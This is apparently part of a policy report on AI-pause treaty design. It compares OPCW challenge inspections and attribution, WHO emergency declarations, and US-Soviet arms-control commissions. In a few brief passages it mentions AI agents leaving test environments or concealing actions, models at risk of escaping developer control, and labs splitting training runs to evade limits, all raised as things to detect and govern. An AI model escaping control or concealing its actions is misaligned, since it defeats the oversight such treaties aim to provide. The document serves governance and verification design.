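A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes a red-light vote, in which three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead requires a green-light vote, in which at least 30 of the 51 members of its future council must approve an inspection.

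| | Chemical weapons: red light | Test ban: green light |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | 30 of 51 to start it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection go ahead | Helps block it |
| Smallest group that can settle the matter | 11 members can let it go ahead, or 9 if accuser and accused both sit on the council | 22 members can block it |

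The difference matters because governments often avoid taking sides. On the nuclear agency's board, for instance, only 17 of 35 members voted to find Syria in non-compliance, and the motion passed. The test ban's required share of yes votes would have been 21 on that board, so the motion would have failed. Under a red-light rule, opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop it. Governments might vote differently on an inspection than on a finding, but the example shows how much power a green-light rule gives members who would rather not decide.

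The test ban's stricter rule makes sense because an inspection under that treaty can cover 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days or longer, so a mistaken one would be a serious intrusion. An AI inspection would usually concern one data centre and evidence that disappears quickly, which favours the red-light rule. The main danger is harassment, since a government could demand an inspection of a rival's laboratory in the week of an important launch. The Convention lets the Council review afterwards whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and consider making it pay. An AI treaty could also limit how many requests each member may make a year.

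### Why no government has asked

The United States has publicly accused several other members of breaking the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. None of these accusations led to a challenge inspection.

One deterrent to requesting an inspection is that the accuser must hand over information that can expose an agent or an intercepted message. The accuser also risks naming the wrong building, or naming the right one too late. The accused state can then present the inspectors' report of no violation as proof of innocence, and may request an inspection of the accuser in return.

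Governments can also take less confrontational steps, such as putting formal questions to a suspected state, which has ten days to reply. In October 2021, 45 countries did this after the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. The OPCW also sent special missions to Syria with the government's consent, so member states could get inspectors in without a formal challenge.

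In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a suspected chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, the previous November and reported nothing inconsistent with the Convention. The strikes destroyed buildings that a challenge team could have searched again.

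The procedure may still deter violations without being used, because a government planning a secret plant has to consider the risk of an inspection. But it did not deter Syria, which hid part of its weapons programme for more than a decade. An AI treaty should not depend on a government being willing to make an accusation. The secretariat could be allowed to start an inspection itself, subject to the same red-light vote, when listed evidence appears, such as an unexplained cluster of chips. It could also choose a few sites at random each year for short-notice inspections. Inspections would then be common enough that requesting one would no longer cause a diplomatic crisis.

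### Who may name the culprit

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals and the 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but the attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. Russia, Syria's ally, could accept a report that chlorine had been released without conceding that Syria had released it.

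The UN Security Council filled the gap in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, with a mandate to name those responsible. The Mechanism blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and it blamed Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which did weaken their evidence. But Russia had first vetoed renewing the mandate in October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. Further vetoes ended the Mechanism in November.

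Britain then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this power belonged to the Security Council and that the OPCW could acquire it only by amending the convention. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so on Russia's reading Syria could have blocked the OPCW from naming Syria as a perpetrator.

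The majority relied on the Conference's general power to oversee the Convention and review compliance. Its case was reasonable, since the Convention already requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report information that might reveal a weapon's origin. But the members had created the power to name a violator in the middle of a dispute and for one country, which made it easier for that country to reject the results. Several delegations raised the argument again in November 2025, and the director-general recounted its history in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). An AI treaty should give its secretariat this power in the original text, before anyone knows whom it will name.

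The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It has published five reports:

| Place and date of attack | Weapon | Named as responsible | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 |
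| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 |

The OPCW (2026) explains in the fifth report that the team establishes facts but cannot make a final finding of non-compliance, which is left to the member states. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", and it cannot compel anyone to give evidence. For Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It also had full access to Syria for the first time in an investigation, because President Bashar al-Assad had fled in December 2024 and the new authorities cooperated.

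Assad's government had rejected the team's conclusions and called the Saraqib report "fabricated", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* records. The team's finding against Islamic State is some evidence that it did not automatically blame Damascus. The team's slowness is a more serious problem for anyone copying the model. Even its fastest report came three years after the attack, partly because the team did not exist until 2019. A breach of an AI pause would have done its harm by then.

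### Suspending Syria and letting it back

After the Ltamenah report, the Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either. According to Newsday (2026), this was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way. It was a mild punishment for gassing civilians, and Assad's government still did not comply.

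Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once the director-general reported that it had done everything the Council had demanded. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had completed none of those measures by late May 2026. Of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration, 19 remained open. Inspectors had just found dozens of undeclared munitions, and the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

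The members had already given themselves a way around the condition. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council restore Syria's rights after "taking into account any progress made". *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that the Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other countries co-sponsored. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) lists the progress the Council welcomed, including an amended declaration and help with verification. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

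The decision was sensible for Syria. The government that hid the weapons had fallen, its successor was helping to find them, and the Conference could suspend Syria's vote again if the cooperation stopped. But lifting an AI pause too early might be impossible to reverse, because a laboratory would keep what it learned from a dangerous training run. An AI treaty should therefore require the secretariat to publish, before the council votes, its view on whether the relaxation condition holds. Waiving the condition should require a larger majority than confirming that it holds.

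### The dissent over Douma

The attack on Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, on 7 April 2018 led to the OPCW's most damaging internal dispute. Two gas cylinders lay in apartment buildings, one of which contained many bodies. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week later, before inspectors had reached the site, so a finding of no chemical attack would have embarrassed three powerful members. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

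Two inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached that conclusion. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the cylinders and the damage around them. In an assessment that leaked in May 2019, he judged that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest that the attack was staged. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the first draft of the mission's interim report, complained that managers had edited it to make the case for chlorine look stronger. He pointed to the low levels of chlorinated compounds in the samples and to toxicologists' doubts that chlorine would cause the victims' symptoms. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, whom members had dismissed in 2002, was among those who called for the inspectors to be heard.

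Fernando Arias, the director-general at the time, stood by the report. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had played a minor supporting role, and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. An inquiry that Arias commissioned concluded that both men had breached confidentiality. The mission had consulted other engineering experts, whose calculations supported the view that the cylinders had fallen from a height.

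The Investigation and Identification Team later spent two years on the case. It concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it could name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team considered whether somebody had staged the scene but found no concrete evidence of this. The dissenters' supporters reject this report too.

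The evidence favours the OPCW on the central question. The later team had more data, more time and fresh experts, and it examined the alternatives directly. But Whelan's complaint about the editing could be justified even if the conclusion was right. Much of the organisation's early reply concerned the two men's roles and the leak, which did not help outsiders judge whether a falling cylinder would have made that hole in the roof. When Russia put the dissent before members of the Security Council, the OPCW had no published exchange between the inspectors and their colleagues with which to answer it.

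The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* already allow inspectors to attach differing observations to a report, but the Douma report had none attached. An AI treaty should make this a right for anyone who worked on a case, including people who have since left. The dissenter would have to identify the disputed evidence by a fixed date, and the rest of the team would have to answer in the same document. Secret data could stay in a restricted annex. The secretariat should also record who changed each draft and why.

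The drawback is that an accused government would quote the dissent, and might press its own nationals on the staff to write one. But governments will quote leaked documents anyway, and a signed technical argument is easier to answer than a leak. Disagreement will also be more common in AI cases, where evaluators often have to estimate probabilities. Suppose a trigger requires a pause when the danger is more than 20% likely, and five evaluators put the probability at 10, 15, 20, 35 and 45%. Their average is 25%, which is enough to require a pause, but the council should know that three of the five estimates were not above 20%.

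## Declaring an emergency on expert advice at the World Health Organization

The OPCW's investigators establish what happened and who did it, but a trigger ruling concerns a danger that may still be growing. The closest precedent for such a ruling is at the World Health Organization (WHO), where one official, the Director-General, can declare a global health emergency. WHO's *International Health Regulations* explains that this power comes from a treaty that binds 196 countries.

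### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

A government that finds an unusual outbreak must first decide whether to report it. It assesses the outbreak against four criteria in an annex to the Regulations: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the event meets any two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

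An AI treaty could use the same form for incidents, with questions such as whether an agent left its test environment, acted on a real system or concealed what it was doing. A laboratory that answered yes to two of the questions would have to report within a day. It would not first have to decide whether the incident was serious enough for a pause, a decision in which it has an obvious stake.

Governments have reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak, since their neighbours may close the border. WHO can therefore act on news reports and other unofficial sources, but it must ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply, though the Regulations contain no penalty for a late answer. If it refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. On 31 December 2019 WHO picked up reports of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan.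 It asked China about them the next day, and China provided information on 3 January.

The Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) gives the current definition, which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so it can cover a previously unknown disease, but experts can disagree about what counts as extraordinary.

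An Emergency Committee advises the Director-General on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General picks its members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one nominated by the affected country. That country can put its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement. If the country and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours about whether there is an emergency, the matter goes to the committee. The Director-General makes the final determination, and neither the committee nor the country can veto it.

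After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports, but these are "non-binding advice". During the west African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for, according to the independent panel that reviewed the response.

WHO's emergency recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they must end by the second annual Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations more than eleven years later. A time limit on an AI pause would need someone outside the body judging the pause who could enforce it.

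A WHO declaration puts far less of a burden on governments than a ruling that forces laboratories to stop work. The cases below are therefore fairly good evidence of how quickly one official can decide, but weaker evidence of whether that official could withstand the pressure a binding decision would bring.

### How long the declarations took

| Outbreak | First report to WHO | Committee's view | Declaration | Approximate delay |
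|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Mid-April 2009 | In favour | 25 April 2009 | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ebola in west Africa | 23 March 2014 | Unanimously in favour | 8 August 2014 | 20 weeks |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | Split on 22 and 23 January, almost all in favour on 30 January | 30 January 2020 | 4 weeks |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | Mostly against, in June and again in July | 23 July 2022 | 11 weeks |

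The delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014 arose before the committee met. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene it until 6 August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. Emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about angering the affected governments and hurting their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

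The committee split about evenly over COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020. China had confirmed fewer than 600 cases, and there was no evidence yet of people infecting one another outside China. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited. A week later China had about 7,700 confirmed cases, partly because it was testing more people, and nearly every committee member favoured declaring an emergency. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

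The lost week probably mattered less than the weeks that followed. Many governments took drastic action only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the Regulations. WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, later said, "We were ringing the bell and people weren't acting" (quoted in DW's *Monkeypox*).

Tedros was bolder about mpox, a viral disease. Fortune (2022) reported that three committee members favoured a declaration in June 2022 and 11 opposed it. By the second meeting, on 21 July, the outbreak had grown from about 3,000 cases in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75. Six members were now in favour and nine against. The committee's advice does not depend on a formal vote, so WHO recorded only that the members had not reached a consensus. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July. He said the virus was spreading rapidly in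 new ways that scientists understood too little (WHO, 2022).

It is hard to judge whether he was right. Cases began to fall in August, but probably more because of vaccination and changes in people's behaviour than because of the declaration. Clare Wenham, a global health researcher quoted in EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, thought the outbreak had clearly met the legal criteria and found it worrying that the committee still could not agree. For a declaration to carry weight, she said, "governments need to trust that the process is the same each time."

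Committees have been inconsistent partly because they have weighed the effects of a declaration as well as the criteria. During an Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. After the third meeting, its acting chair said a declaration would gain nothing and might do a lot of harm, since other countries might restrict travel and trade. That is a judgement about the response, and an expert panel on AI would be tempted to make one too when its answer could stop work worth billions of dollars. The treaty should therefore ask the experts only how likely it is that the trigger condition is met.

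### Declaring before the committee met

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over another Ebola epidemic, in Congo and Uganda, before convening the committee. No Director-General had acted in that order before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

The evidence was limited but alarming. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Congo's Ituri province. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. Two infected travellers with no apparent link to each other had turned up in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours. WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than the confirmed figures. Its statement initially included a case in Kinshasa that a second test ruled out, and WHO corrected it the same day.

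The inference was sound. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, of whom 5,678 had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The early declaration did not contain the epidemic, which spread amid fighting and with no approved vaccine at the outset. A body overseeing AI could likewise be right to call a pause on the first evidence and still fail if AI laboratories and governments had no plan for what to do next.

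### The unnamed committee of 2009

The 2009 influenza emergency was the fastest of the four cases in the table and did the most damage to confidence in WHO's advisers. A new strain, swine flu, had appeared in Mexico and the United States. Chan declared an emergency on 25 April, and on 11 June she raised a separate WHO pandemic alert to phase 6, its highest level. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so the decision was worth a lot of money to the manufacturers. The disease proved milder for most people than experts had feared, and governments had millions of doses left over.

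WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the emergency, saying this protected them from outside pressure. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter into the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidelines. Some had done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs or vaccines. One had written WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs and consulted for Roche, which sells the antiviral Tamiflu. The experts had disclosed such ties elsewhere, but WHO had not published them with the guidelines. Because the committee was anonymous, outsiders could not check whether its members had similar ties.

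Critics also noticed that WHO had edited a web page in May 2009 to remove a statement that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths. The edit raised a suspicion like the one AI laboratories face when they revise a danger threshold that a model is approaching.

A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and called for clearer rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. WHO had appointed the reviewers, so their conclusion could not satisfy everyone, but the timing of phase 6 supports it. Phase 6 depended on geographic spread, and the virus had reached 74 countries by 11 June 2009, so it is hard to see how honest advisers could have avoided recommending it.

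WHO published the committee members' names and declared interests in August 2010, when the emergency ended. It now names members during an emergency, as in *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*, and they must declare their interests before they advise.

Secrecy would protect AI experts even less. Few people are qualified to judge a frontier model, and the laboratories know most of them, so a company could probably guess who was on the panel while the public could not. An AI body should publish the members' names, past employers and shareholdings before the panel first meets. It should also ask governments and laboratories to disclose any contracts that a trigger ruling would bring into effect. The vaccine contracts were legitimate, but critics could cite them as a motive for declaring the emergency.

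### One official or a committee

The usual argument for a committee is that a group makes fewer mistakes than one person. If 15 experts each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 95% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because the experts read the same reports and may all be misled in the same way.

A majority vote can also apply the wrong standard of proof. A member who thinks an emergency is 40% likely will naturally vote no. If all 15 members thought so, the vote would be unanimous against declaring, even though their estimate was twice the 20% standard from the earlier example. An official who can ask members for their probabilities and act on them avoids this problem. The six votes in favour on mpox may have justified a declaration on similar grounds, though Tedros did not explain his decision that way.

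A single official can also act within hours and is clearly responsible for any delay. But under almost the same rules, Tedros deferred to a divided committee in 2020, went against most of its members in 2022 and acted before consulting it in 2026. He may have learned from experience, and the diseases were different. Even so, a government joining an AI treaty on this model would accept the judgement of whoever held the office.

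That person would also be an obvious target for pressure. WHO's members elect the Director-General and provide much of the organization's money through voluntary contributions. In January 2020 Tedros needed China's cooperation to get experts into the country, and he travelled to Beijing two days before the declaration. The split in the committee is enough to explain the delay, so this doesn't show that China caused it. But an official who needs something from the government under scrutiny will find it hard to prove that they acted independently.

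The Regulations work poorly when a government is unwilling to cooperate. In 2026 Tedros declared an emergency before going to the committee, after consulting Congo and Uganda, whose frankness WHO praised. If they had disagreed with him, he would have had to consult the committee first. Under a similar rule for AI, the laboratory's home government would often object, so a declaration would have to wait for the committee in the cases where speed mattered most.

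An AI treaty could keep the 2026 sequence but drop the need for agreement. The director-general of the AI body would order a hold of up to 14 days and publish the reasons. Within a week, a named panel would publish each member's estimate of the probability that the trigger condition held. The hold would lapse unless the average exceeded the agreed standard. A mistaken or hostile director-general could stop a laboratory for only a week, if the treaty forbade a second hold on the same evidence.

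Panel members should be able to explain their disagreements too. Any member of WHO's Review Committee, which advises on how the Regulations work, can already attach a dissent, with reasons, to the committee's report. The Emergency Committee has no equivalent rule and produces only a brief summary of its proceedings, although its advice is much more urgent and its members disagree in public view.

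### A second level of alarm

A yes-or-no declaration gives the Director-General only one level of alert for both a dangerous regional outbreak and a worldwide catastrophe. The panel that reviewed the 2014 Ebola response suggested an intermediate alert below the emergency level, so that help could arrive sooner. In June 2024, WHO's members instead amended the Regulations to add a level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency".

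This is an emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

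The words "at high risk" are worth copying because they allow the Director-General to act before hospitals are full. An AI trigger could similarly cover a model at high risk of escaping its developer's control, and the treaty could specify how probable the escape must be.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and initially applied to 182 of the 196 countries. New Vision reported that eleven had rejected them. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had a later deadline, rejected them in March 2026, according to a WHO circular. Some rejections did not signal firm opposition. Germany's constitution required a ratifying law, which its cabinet approved only days before the deadline in July 2025, and Germany withdrew its rejection in February 2026.

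The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations as a matter of principle on 18 July 2025. Two cabinet members, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Marco Rubio, said the rejection protected American sovereignty, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. Yet the amendments leave WHO's recommendations non-binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* notes. The United States, by far WHO's largest financial backer, had already begun a 12-month withdrawal from the organisation in January 2025, according to a Reuters report reposted by Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave.

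Health rules can survive such gaps because each country that follows them still gets some protection. A pause would not survive if the trigger bound Chinese laboratories but the United States had opted out. Individual countries should therefore not be able to reject changes to an AI trigger. The United States also refused even an advisory alarm, which is a bad sign for a binding one.

The 2026 Ebola epidemic was an early test of the two levels. Tedros declared an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as very high in Congo, high in Uganda and the wider region, and low elsewhere, and gives separate recommendations to affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else. An AI body could also match its response to the risk by stopping work on one model, ordering urgent tests at laboratories with comparable models,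 and asking other laboratories only to check their logs.

Grading also makes early action easier to justify. If a two-week hold is a fifth as burdensome as a full pause and would prevent the same harm, the probability needed to justify it falls from 20% to about 5%.

The drawback is that governments may ignore every level below the top one. The world responded slowly to the COVID-19 emergency before anyone at WHO said "pandemic", which suggests that they would. A cautious official may also choose the middle level as a compromise, without asking whether the evidence supports it. The 2009 phases had a different fault. They measured how far influenza had spread but not how severe it was, so a fairly mild disease reached the highest level.

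An AI treaty probably needs only two alert levels, a hold and a full pause, each with a specific duty. An alert without duties would be easier to agree on, but laboratories could carry on as before. The level should depend on how dangerous the model is and how well its developer can contain it. The number of laboratories with similar models should affect only how many must stop.

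## When two rival powers judge each other's compliance

A director-general can declare an emergency only if governments have agreed to create the office. The United States and China may never agree to one for AI. They have the leading laboratories, so a pause between them would achieve much of what a wider treaty could and would probably be faster to negotiate. But neither has ever let an outside body rule on limits to its nuclear arsenal. President Trump rejected global regulation of AI when he met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty provides for a US-China council.

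Without a judge, each side watches the other and takes its suspicions to a joint commission. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did this for about half a century. Such a commission can make a finding only if the accused side agrees, so in practice each government decides for itself whether the other has cheated.

| Treaty and commission | Evidence | Who could rule | Main dispute | How long it lasted |
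|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: Standing Consultative Commission | Each side's own satellites, notices of dismantling, voluntary information | Nobody | Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 to October 1989, when Moscow admitted the violation |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: Special Verification Commission | Data exchanges, inspections until 2001, then mainly each side's own intelligence | Nobody | 9M729 missile | 2013 to August 2019, when the treaty ended |
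| New START: Bilateral Consultative Commission | Twice-yearly data, notifications, up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Nobody | Resuming inspections | August 2022 to February 2026, when the treaty expired |

### The commission that worked in private

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and a companion agreement capped the number of missile launchers. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, known as "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the ABM Treaty, the Standing Consultative Commission could "consider" questions about compliance. The commission could not demand a document, vote on a violation or set a deadline, and the parties supplied information voluntarily.

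The commission was small, with a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers from each government, and it usually met in Geneva. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of the eight questions the United States had raised by then, most of which ended fairly well. In 1973, for example, the United States noticed the Soviet Union building a new type of silo, which would have broken the agreement if it was for missiles. The Soviet side said the silos were launch-control centres. American intelligence eventually agreed, and Washington closed the case in early 1977.

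In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 51 old launchers. Before the Americans could complain, it admitted that 41 were unfinished and agreed not to start sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers until the dismantling was done. The Soviets objected to shelters of about 2,700 square feet that American crews had been putting over missile silos during building work, because the shelters blocked the view from above. The United States denied any violation but made the shelters almost 50% smaller.

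The State Department wrote this account while the government was asking the Senate to approve another arms treaty, so it had a reason to make the commission look good. But the commission did settle ambiguous cases before they became public accusations, which matters a lot when two rivals watch each other. Suppose each side has a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and any unresolved alarm ends the agreement. The agreement's chance of surviving five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If talks clear up seven alarms in eight, that chance rises to about 88%.

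Both American commissioners who testified in 1979 credited privacy for much of this success. The commission's rules forbade publishing its proceedings without both sides' consent. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, said that privacy let the two sides clarify an ambiguous event before outsiders concluded that the agreement was failing. An AI commission would need some of the same privacy, particularly if the evidence included a laboratory's secrets. But a private settlement would not reassure anyone outside the commission, including laboratories in other countries that had been asked to join the pause.

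### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The commission's record was much worse when one side had knowingly broken the rules. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In July 1983 American intelligence detected such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointing northeast across Soviet territory.

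*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange in the commission, based on a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building the radar until the two sides resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space. Ellis replied that the radar could not follow the launch or landing of Soviet spacecraft from its position, and that it closely resembled known early-warning radars.

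The Soviet excuse exploited an agreed statement attached to the treaty that exempted large radars built to track objects in space, so the case depended partly on the radar's purpose. An AI agreement that banned large training runs but exempted safety research would invite the same argument, unless it required laboratories to publish nearly all the exempt work, as Lifland and colleagues propose.

Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. In an internal note written that December, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party Central Committee official, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. The note also recorded that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space. The Soviet Union had its own complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain, which made it easier to present the dispute as a quarrel between equals.

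The decisive pressure came from outside the commission. In August 1988 the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) threatened to declare a material breach, which could have justified leaving the treaty. It said the radar made new arms agreements impossible and that the Soviets had to dismantle it, not just stop construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the review meeting ended with the Soviets still refusing to do so.

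By then the Soviets found it harder to admit the violation than to fix it. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the radar had become a matter of "face". The U.S. State Department's memo to the secretary of state, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, discussed letting the Soviets dismantle the radar and save some of their investment by building a space facility on the site. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out.

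An independent judge could probably have ruled within months, since the rule was clear and the building was visible by satellite. A ruling would have given other governments a reason to believe the American account, and perhaps given Soviet reformers an argument to use at home. It might not have brought the radar down any sooner, because the Soviet leadership already knew the facts. The six-year delay did limited harm because the radar never became operational, but a breach of an AI pause would have to be judged much faster.

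### The missile that ended a treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, but the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States began to suspect that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the treaty, it relied on its own intelligence.

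According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence found that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A laboratory could similarly train a model at one site under an exemption and finish it elsewhere in runs that each stay under the limit. Inspectors would have to follow the model from site to site and add up all its training.

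The first signs of a problem appeared in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that the intelligence agencies took six years to reach a finding. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. It later gave Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name in late 2017, then said that it could not fly 500 km. The treaty's commission met about the matter in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress.

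In January 2019 Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but American and other NATO officials stayed away because they could not determine the missile's range by looking at its canister.

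The American case was persuasive, and NATO endorsed it. But the United States never published its flight data, so governments outside the alliance had to trust one party to the dispute. In August 2019 the United States withdrew, which was the strongest response the treaty allowed, but its withdrawal also released Russia from the ban it was violating.

### New START and the loss of inspections

New START, which took effect in 2011, produced the best evidence of the three treaties. Both countries declared their strategic weapons twice a year, reported changes and showed each other new types of missile. Inspectors checked samples of the declarations on site, under rules detailed enough to specify that they could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year,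 handled practical problems but could not impose a decision. Russia objected for years to how the United States had converted some launchers and bombers.

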